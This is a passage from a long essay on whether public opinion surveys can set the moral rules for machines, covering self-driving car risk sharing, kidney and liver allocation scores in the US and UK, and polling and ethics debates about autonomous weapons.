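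Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a related objection in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). They start from the premise that everyone affected by an AI system should have good reason to accept what it does, even when the question is morally controversial. That reason could be epistemic (the system's answer is likely to be correct) or political (the answer comes from a process with legitimate authority over people who disagree). They argue that crowdsourcing supplies neither. If a car that followed the majority view killed the father of someone who believes age should never matter, learning that 75% of website visitors disagreed with her would give her no reason to think she was mistaken, and she never agreed to be bound by their answers.

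This is a strong objection to using Noothigattu's system alone, but the standard is demanding. Schuster and Kilov think that two leading methods of training chatbots also fail it, and they describe accommodating moral disagreement as an open problem. An act of parliament does better on the political side, because the daughter could vote, campaign and go to court, but it has no obvious epistemic advantage. A constitutional court's ruling doesn't show that something is morally right either, so a defender of the German rules needs an argument connecting law to morality, just as a pollster needs one connecting preference to morality.

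### Dividing risk instead of choosing victims

Real cars can only estimate how likely each outcome is, but much of this dispute rests on the assumption that they can predict exactly who will die. Some researchers and officials have tried to replace the question of whom to sacrifice with that of how to share out risk.

The European Commission asked 14 experts for advice. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), contains 20 recommendations. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's makers, chaired the group, but the group did not recommend following the survey. It suggested comparing each category of road user's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists account for 3% of the hours people spend on the road and 9% of the deaths, they suffer three times their share. Regulators could then require cars to slow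 down near cyclists or leave them more room until the imbalance shrinks.

The group attached two conditions to this: the car must be able to detect the people concerned reliably, and extra protection for one category must not raise the total harm to another above its present level. It also argued that giving cyclists more room would not mean valuing their lives more highly, because the purpose is to correct an existing inequality.

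The experts treat dilemmas as an extreme case of the same problem, because it may be impossible to say when ordinary risk management becomes a choice between victims. They consider a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if it followed the principles of risk throughout the events that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They don't prescribe an outcome. This approach directs attention to speed and distance, where, as the Uber crash showed, much can go wrong before a dilemma arises.

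The experts would also let cars be more careful around young children, whose movements are hard to predict, and around wheelchair users. This does not conflict with the German ban on personal characteristics, which applies only once the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. Slowing down near a school is an ordinary precaution. If the car later had to choose between a child and an adult, it could no longer count the child's age in the child's favour.

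Sharing out risk still requires a decision about what is fair. Suppose a car has two possible routes, and each carries the following risk of death:

| Route | Pedestrian | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 8% |

A car that minimises total risk takes route A, while one that protects whoever is worst off takes route B, because the highest risk anybody faces there is 4% instead of 6%. Over 10,000 such encounters, route A would kill about 600 people, all of them pedestrians. Route B would kill about 800, half of them passengers, so protecting the worst off would lead to about 200 more deaths.

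Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian or the passenger should prefer route A, because its average risk is 3% instead of 4%. The German commission's reasoning about unidentified victims therefore favours A. But a person who never rides in such cars should prefer B, which is also supported by the commission's rule that people who create risks must not sacrifice those who don't. The German rules therefore do not settle which route to take, even though the choice does not involve anyone's age or sex.

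Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich turned such principles into working software in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). Their program evaluates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path it estimates everyone's risk, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It then combines five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to the worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and don't impose more than a maximum acceptable risk on anyone. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

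A simplified version shows how the principles trade off. Give each route the cost

Cost = *a* × (total risk) + *b* × (highest individual risk)

and let the car take the cheaper one. Route A costs 6*a* + 6*b* and route B costs 8*a* + 4*b*, so the car takes B whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Adding a penalty for unequal risks would push it further towards B, because the two people's risks differ by six points on route A and not at all on route B. A maximum acceptable risk of 5% would rule out route A altogether, whatever the weights.

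This is an improvement on a survey about cases where someone is certain to die, because a car can use it in everyday driving, such as when overtaking a cyclist. But choosing *a*, *b* and the maximum is still a moral decision that somebody has to make, and neither the simulations nor the list of principles can show which values are right.

Researchers have begun to ask the public about such risks. In 2019 Björn Meder and colleagues reported two experiments in which 1,638 people judged whether a car should stay in its lane or swerve when either action might cause a collision. Many thought staying in the lane and braking hard was a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected harm. In hindsight, their judgements of staying also varied less, whereas they judged a swerve more harshly if it turned out badly. In 2024 Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl reported a representative survey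 in Germany in which people adjusted how a self-driving car should position itself in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to take on some risk themselves to protect other road users, and did not simply try to avoid collisions.

That second result somewhat supports route B. It also suggests that the conflict between approving of a self-sacrificing car and refusing to buy one may be milder when the car only shifts small risks. People may give up a percentage point of safety more readily than their lives. But the cars were hypothetical, and willingness to accept some risk doesn't show how many additional deaths people would accept for a fairer distribution of risk.

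### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law starts with how well a car drives rather than how it chooses between victims. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make roads in Great Britain safer with these cars than without them.

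The phrase comes from criminal law, where driving counts as careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. It is a standard for how people ought to drive, and many drivers fail to meet it. A car only as safe as the average driver would also fall short, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The standard works well for crashes like the one in Tempe, because a careful driver would have been watching the road and would not have forgotten where a pedestrian had been walking a second earlier.

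The careful-driver standard gives much less guidance when every option harms somebody. Courts don't expect a careful driver to make a perfect decision in a sudden emergency, but engineers decide the car's behaviour in advance, so they can't claim the same allowance. The standard probably rules out choosing victims by age, since careful driving doesn't involve checking who is older before steering, but it leaves open whether a car may put one pedestrian at risk to protect three.

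Ministers have had to fill in the details since the Act passed. In June 2025 the government said that companies could start small pilots of taxi and bus services with no safety driver from spring 2026. It expected to bring the whole Act into force, including the full system for authorising self-driving cars, in the second half of 2027.

The Act's two aims concern overall safety and don't specify how it should be shared among road users. A fleet could halve deaths among car passengers, slightly increase those among cyclists, and still make the roads safer overall. The European experts' conditions would forbid this because cyclists would be harmed more than they are now. British ministers could also forbid it by adding a principle about the distribution of risk to their statement.

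## Kidney allocation and moral preferences given without haste

People in the driving experiments were inconsistent partly because they had so little time. A committee can spend months on the rules for allocating kidneys, and people who answer surveys about those rules can take as long as they like. If haste were the main obstacle to learning what people value, it should be much easier to learn what they value in kidney allocation.

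### How a kidney exchange works

Many people who need a kidney know someone who would give them one but is medically incompatible, often because of blood type. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can trade donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Three or four pairs can also swap in a circle. Surgeons then do all the operations at once, because a donor might back out after their relative has received a kidney. A donor who has no particular patient in mind can start a chain of transplants. With many pairs, there are too many possible combinations to compare by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use an algorithm to find the best set of swaps. In most of them, a committee sets the weight given to each possible transplant, and the algorithm looks for the set with the highest total weight.

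### Turning choices between patients into weights

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested whether the public could supply such weights. They first asked 100 people online to name four patient features that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often (80 for, 10 against), followed by health habits such as diet and drug use (53 and 5), general health problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 and 9), and having dependants (18 and 5). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

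The researchers reduced the top three features to two values each, which gives eight possible patients. Another 289 people imagined that they were responsible for a single kidney and chose between every possible pair of these patients, making 28 choices each. To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. If patient *i* has the score *p*ᵢ and patient *j* has the score *p*ⱼ, then

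P(*i* gets the kidney) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers gave the most popular patient a score of 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
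| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that the 30-year-old who drank heavily gets the kidney over the 70-year-old who hardly drank, both otherwise healthy, in 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) of choices, or about 60%.

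The scores measure only how consistently people choose, as do the values of life in the driving experiments, which correspond to the natural logarithms of these scores. Nobody in the survey said that a healthy young light drinker should outweigh four otherwise identical patients with skin cancer in remission, but an exchange that added up the scores would reach that result, since four times 0.236 is less than 1.

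Freedman and colleagues avoided this by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. In one of their examples, a pair whose patient has blood type A can swap with either of two pairs whose patients have type B. Either swap gives two people kidneys, so the standard algorithm's choice between the type B patients depends on technical details of the software. If those two patients were the heavy drinker and the 70-year-old, the new algorithm would always choose the heavy drinker, although about 40% of people would have chosen the 70-year-old.

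The researchers compared the two algorithms in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched every kind of patient at roughly that rate, but the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all of the change affected pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. An elderly heavy drinker in a pair with an easier combination of blood types had about the same chance of a match under either algorithm.

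The size of the scores hardly affected who got kidneys. When the researchers kept the order but made the scores almost equal (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), nearly the same patients got them. This makes survey data safer to use here than in programming a car, which would have to compare deaths with risks. It also means that the order has to be right, and in close cases it may depend on a small majority.

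Freedman and colleagues present the work as a demonstration and don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, and medical experts to explain, for instance, what skin cancer in remission means for survival. Another problem is that participants had to choose one of the two patients. Like visitors to the Moral Machine, they couldn't say that both had an equal claim, which is when a lottery seems most natural.

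### The same choice on another day

People usually answer each survey question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered on the screen to make the repeated cases harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

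One of the repeated cases in the larger study looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose A in 52.9% of answers. On average, a participant gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. Results were similar for the other two controversial cases. When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated case.

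Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers in any two sessions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A researcher who asks only once cannot tell which answers are the unusual ones.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the controversial cases, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. In the case above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some may have been indifferent, in which case they could choose A one day and B another without changing their view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

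The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session. Models of two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, while models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on about 74%. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model was fitted to only about 60 answers. When the researchers tested the method on answers generated by a perfectly consistent rule, models of different sessions agreed only about 88% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from fitting models to so little data.

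Averaging over many people removes some of the instability. If people are equally likely to err in either direction, their errors move the overall result towards 50% but don't reverse the majority. Boerstler and colleagues rightly doubt that the 52.9% for patient A shows a real preference, but the small sample of 52 participants is a bigger reason for doubt than the changes of mind. Averaging across people also doesn't help a tool that is meant to reflect one particular doctor's views.

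The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, mostly in the United States, so doctors or kidney patients might be either more or less consistent. Removing the time limit also doesn't make people deliberate. Half of the answers to the controversial cases took 7 seconds or less, which is under the limit that Suter and Hertwig set for their hurried group. Freedman's participants took an average of 7 minutes for the whole survey, or at most 15 seconds per choice.

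### What one answer leaves out

Even a consistent answer doesn't show how the person reached it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about choices between kidney patients. Participants weighed the same features differently, used rules of thumb to simplify the choice, and were sometimes unsure of their answers or changed their minds. The researchers warn that a model that doesn't represent how people decide can be unreliable, and that people may then stop trusting it.

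Suppose someone gives the kidney to whoever will gain more years of life, unless the difference is under five years, in which case the patient who has waited longer gets it. A model that adds up weighted features can't represent this rule, because it gives each extra year of life the same value in every case. It might predict most of the person's answers and still fail near the five-year threshold, where the choice is difficult. More flexible models can learn such a rule, but they need far more than 28 answers.

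A single answer to a close case is therefore weak evidence of a considered view. The person may have no settled preference, may be following a rule that the model can't express, or may have spent only a few seconds on the question. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's kidney preferences repeatedly over time. That would help separate settled views from passing ones, as would offering "no preference" as an answer. But a stable view isn't necessarily a considered one. Someone might choose the thinner patient ten times in a row and be unable to defend the choice. To find out whether a view is considered, researchers have to tell people the relevant facts, ask for their reasons, and let them revise their answers after hearing objections.

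### Fairness from a machine, benefit from a doctor

Answers also depend on whom the survey describes as making the decision. A 2025 study by Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff found that people more often want fairness from a machine than from a human when scarce resources are allocated, which is the value fork that Chen and Xie cite. For a kidney, the greatest benefit might mean giving it to the patient who will live longest, while fairness might mean drawing lots or going by time on the waiting list.

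This raises a concern about Freedman's method, because the participants imagined allocating the kidney themselves, but the exchange would put their preferences into a computer program. If Kneer and Viehoff's result holds for kidneys, some people who would favour the 30-year-old themselves might want a program to treat the two patients equally. Researchers could test this by repeating the 28 comparisons with a lottery as a third option and telling some participants that a doctor will decide and others that an algorithm will.

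If the two groups differed, someone would still have to explain why the difference should matter. People may think that a doctor can recognise an exceptional case and a program can't, which would be a good reason to want simpler rules for the program. Or they may just find it unpleasant for a computer to rank human beings, although the patient who doesn't get the kidney is equally badly off whether a doctor or a program decides.

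### How Britain ranks liver patients

A liver patient in Britain depends on a score that doctors and statisticians designed, with some public consultation. Before 2018, according to a presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. On 20 March 2018 the National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this system for livers from donors who have died by brain death. (Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to transplant centres.) Most of these livers now go first to a named patient anywhere in the country, chosen with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe its two statistical models, one for survival on the waiting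 list and one for survival after a transplant:

Transplant Benefit Score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

The models use 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. On its page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to bring more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

The score favours older patients, even though younger ones have more years to gain. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that the models count only the next five years, because the developers had no readily available data for longer periods. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3.5 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 60-year-old would live 2.5 years without and 15 with. Over a lifetime, the younger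 patient gains 26.5 years and the older one 12.5. If counting stops at five years, the younger one gains 1.5 and the older one 2.5, so the liver goes to the 60-year-old.

The limit also defeats much of the score's purpose. About 85% of patients are alive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is about 4.5 years for nearly everyone. As Narayanan and colleagues note, most of the difference between patients comes from how soon they would die without a transplant. The old system also put the sickest patient first, though only within each centre.

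Some arguments support this result. In the example, the 60-year-old would die a year sooner, and another liver might arrive in time for the 30-year-old. A score that counted whole lifetimes could rank a younger patient who could safely wait above an older one with weeks to live. After the scheme began, allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became about equal across ages. Someone who thinks everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying could call that an improvement. But the scheme had promised to increase the years of life saved, and someone who wants to save the most years could not call it an improvement.

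The defence depends on younger patients eventually getting their turn. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *The Lancet* that confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

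The scheme's overall effect on deaths is also less clear than its supporters suggest. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that, in the years after the change, 6% to 12% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The later period includes the pandemic, and national sharing of livers began at the same time as the score, so these figures can't isolate the score's effect. Based on other follow-up studies, Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saves more lives than the old one, but they suspect that part of the gain comes from national sharing.

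Narayanan and colleagues complain more broadly that automation favours utilitarian reasoning because benefits are easy to calculate and desert is not. Many young patients were born with liver disease, for example, while some older ones damaged their livers by drinking. But Freedman's study did measure how drinking affects people's choices. By its scores, people would choose a light drinker over an otherwise identical heavy drinker about 91% of the time. Such a penalty is easy to calculate, but no committee wants to defend it in public, as Narayanan and colleagues also recognise.

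### Who noticed the problems

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the authorities through their official consultation that the five-year limit would undercount what younger patients stood to gain. The developers kept the limit, and kept it again when they revised the score in 2022. In their 2024 paper on the score, they listed the limit among its weaknesses but didn't mention the effect on the young.

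Doctors and researchers found another fault in the score by examining its results. It predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than the same patient without cancer, so people with cancer rarely received livers during its first three years. This was hard to see in the formulas because the developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, and each looked reasonable. The error appeared only when someone put the same patient through both. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates on 4 October 2022. The following March, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) used the case in *The Lancet* to argue for transparency.

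The age problem got wide attention only after Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that a score would determine her place on the list. Health officials told her repeatedly that she wouldn't understand it. She found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and it showed her how much her age counted against her. The *Financial Times* published her story in November 2023.

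The list of 28 factors published by NHS Blood and Transplant gave little help in spotting either fault. It includes age, but a reader might well assume that this factor helps the young. The calculator was more useful because it let an outsider change one fact about a patient and see how the score changed. An opinion survey about the factors would probably have missed the problem too. The preference for a 60-year-old over a 30-year-old followed from a technical decision about how many years of data to use, and no one had chosen it deliberately.

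A formal review of the scheme followed, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute in March 2025. That September, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for independent experts to check the calculation, a public explanation of it, and a review of how it weights age. The patient groups also wanted quality of life to count. Including it would involve another moral choice because, as Narayanan and colleagues warn, adjusting for quality of life can push disabled people down the list.

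By December 2025 the committee had finished its review, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the changes would be implemented under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe had co-written the critical letter in *The Lancet*. Counting more than five years of survival would need longer records or assumptions about survival beyond them. It would also move some livers back to younger patients, so those making the changes have to decide how many extra deaths among older patients on the waiting list they would accept for more years of life overall.

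## Autonomous weapons and the public conscience

Public opinion about weapons might have legal force of its own, unlike opinion about driverless cars or kidney allocation, because treaties on the conduct of war mention the "public conscience". Campaigners argue that if most people find it abhorrent for a machine to decide to kill, that is a reason for the law to forbid it.

### From a ship's gun to a drone that searches

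An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). Someone still has to switch it on, but its sensors and a stored description of the target then determine what it attacks. The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where (Anews, 2026, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*). A drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

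The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has fitted to its ships since 1980, meets the definition. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, assesses the threat and fires unless the crew stop it. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 600 mph a missile covers a mile in six seconds, so the crew have no time to discuss the shot. They have already made the important decisions, because the gun defends a small area around the ship and fires at things that behave like missiles.

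Other weapons fly to an area and search it. The best-known one alleged to have hunted people is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. It can fly to a location, select a target and kill without a remote operator, according to Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021). A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that fighters retreating in Libya the year before "were hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon attacked them. The panel also described what the weapons could do without a data link, but that doesn't show that anyone used them that way. The panel did not say whether anybody was hurt.

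A Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovsky, told *New Scientist* that a military unit near Bakhmut once released ten drones that attacked whatever their software found, killing Russian soldiers. But HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays that he did not oversee the trial and that no recording of the attacks exists. The unit sent piloted drones afterwards and inferred from what these showed that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers. In August 2026, Larson reported that experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

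Better evidence exists for an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. According to Ukrainian investigators, whose account to the *New York Times* is summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), operators sent the drone to the station, where it was supposed to pick its own target, probably a propane tank. Drones of this type carried a camera and a cheap minicomputer but no antenna. The missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone without one could also follow a fixed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The investigators relied more on unencrypted code that, they said, showed which objects the software was trained to attack.

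All of this comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper's reporters photographed the insides of two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. If the account is right, the drone was searching for tanks, not people, and the three died because they were close to something its software was trained to recognise. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

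### A treaty clause about conscience

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the Russian lawyer and diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed what is now called the Martens Clause, which covers situations that no treaty provides for. Under the version adopted in 1977 in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in these situations remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

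Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic built a case on this clause in *Heed the Call* (2018). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. No treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons.
2. Where treaties are silent, states must consider the principles of humanity and the public conscience.
3. Opinion polls, together with statements by scientists, religious leaders, companies and governments, show that the public conscience rejects these weapons.
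4. So states should ban them.

Lawyers disagree about the second step. On a cautious reading, the clause is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies where no treaty rule does. On a broader reading, it helps courts interpret unclear rules. Public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by itself only on the most ambitious reading. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance, despite decades of protest against them. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, holds that these laws already restrict autonomous weapons but don't settle every question about them.

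The third step depends partly on polls. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported that 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 26% favoured them. The polling company Ipsos has since surveyed people in many countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of these weapons, which, unlike current drones, can select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In 2018, across 26 countries, 61% were opposed and 22% in favour. In the winter of 2020–21, across 28 countries, the figures were 62% and 21%. India was an exception, with more supporters than opponents. In 2018 two-thirds of opponents said one reason was that machines should not be allowed to kill.

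The wording is fairly neutral, although mentioning a moral review may hint that something is wrong. More seriously, it leaves out why an army might use such a weapon and what it would use instead. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how much this context matters in two survey experiments with Americans, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). People became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that nobody should be confident about what the public thinks of a technology it hardly knows.

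Campaigners could reply that he mostly gave reasons in favour, and that a story about a child killed by mistake would have pushed opinion the other way. It probably would have, but polls that shift with the reasons people are given look even less like the dictates of public conscience.

A poll may also measure the wrong thing. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran to a sample of Americans, and about 59% said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million civilians to spare 20,000 American soldiers. No campaigner would accept this as the public conscience, so a majority is not enough by itself, as with cars. "Conscience" suggests a considered view, which a single poll question can't establish. Human Rights Watch partly meets this objection by also relying on the considered statements of experts and governments.

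### The same strike by a pilot, a drone and an AI

Pollsters ask about weapons in general, but psychologists have asked people to judge a single decision. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz described a military dilemma in three surveys. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision was made by a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI.

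More than 80% of the participants included in the analysis thought the strike should go ahead, whether a human or a machine was deciding. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but the decision made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. The researchers suspect this is because people picture the pilot, but not the machines, in a chain of command, where superiors support the decision to launch and cancelling seems to defy them.

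The agreement about what should happen comes only from participants who were comfortable making moral judgments about the machine, which was just 72% for the AI and 51% for the drone. Those left out may well include people who find the idea of a drone making this choice absurd or repugnant. Participants were also asked what the machine should do once it had the decision, so they could answer and still think, as Bigman and Gray's participants tended to, that a machine should never have been given that decision.

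An experiment by the same laboratory bears on whether people see being killed by a machine as a special kind of wrong. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story of the runaway mine train so that the single miner's body slows the train, making his death the means of saving the other four. Of the 199 participants, 36% of those who read that the train was diverted called the decision morally wrong, compared with 16% of those who read that it was not diverted. It made no difference whether a repairman or a robot had decided. If people felt that a machine degrades the person it kills, one might expect them to judge the robot more harshly here. Still, the robot's job was to inspect railway switches, and people may feel differently about a machine built to kill.

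### Cadets and their advisers

Armies are also likely to use machines that recommend an attack and leave the decision to a person. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied how such advice affects future officers. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person doing the same job for the other 21.

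The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose among five outcomes:

| Option | Who is sacrificed | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers | 6 million |
| 3 | Some of each | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians | 4 million |

They first answered without advice, and 61% chose one of the three compromises. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and they answered again. Finally, it recommended that they minimise civilian deaths instead, and they answered a third time.

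After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer. About a third of the cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their original one did, and only one finished with an answer that protected them less.

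Tossell and colleagues conclude that a robot can influence moral judgments as effectively as a human. The percentages are almost identical (48.8% and 47.6%), but with so few cadets the data would also fit a robot that was 25 percentage points more or less persuasive than a person. The researchers planned to test whether the two effects were close enough to call equal, but they report no result. No cadets answered three times without advice, so some may have changed their answers only because someone asked them to reconsider. One cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the study's name for the assistant, which raises doubt about how much three months of teamwork mattered.

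Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals. The group still changed its answers about as often as the other group, and those who changed usually cited the number of deaths, not faith in the robot. Advice can apparently influence people by drawing their attention to one consideration, even when they don't respect its source.

The machine in this study gave reasonable arguments for both sides, whereas Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the effect of worthless advice in 2024. In a simulated drone mission, their participants decided whether targets they had briefly seen were enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

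### Whether a machine should ever make the choice

The strongest case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on their making mistakes. Even if a machine killed only people whom soldiers could lawfully kill, many opponents would still object that nobody had considered whether each particular person had to die. A Red Cross expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) says that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner argues that a human pilot can hesitate or decide differently at the last moment, and he doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy.

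Sceptics answer that an artillery shell cannot show mercy either, and that the gunner miles away never sees who dies. But the gunner, or the officer giving the order, picked that target, whereas someone who releases a searching drone has picked only a description and an area. This is a difference of degree, because an officer who shells a whole hillside has also picked an area. The objection to autonomous weapons is therefore most persuasive against those that search widely and for a long time.

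A related demand is for *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It requires that a human understand, and be able to decide, when a machine uses force. Having someone press a button is not enough. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant before they approved a strike. The Israeli army replied that analysts had to examine every target independently. If the report is accurate, a human approved each death and controlled very little. The crew of a ship with a Phalanx approve no single shot, yet they may have more control, because they know what the gun will fire at and can turn it off. Holbrook's results suggest that even an operator with plenty of time might defer to the machine. (Control also matters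 for blame, since without it a responsibility gap is more likely.)

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins object to building machines with moral judgment. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for it and find none good enough. One common reason is that machines will inevitably end up in situations where lives are at stake. They reply that being in such a situation doesn't require moral reasoning. A therapy dog, for example, works with vulnerable patients without needing a theory of ethics. Designers, they argue, can instead make a machine safe or keep it out of the situation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that a machine could reason better about morality than people do, since people don't agree on the right answers. They want companies to stop selling robots that supposedly reason about morality until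 someone provides a better justification.

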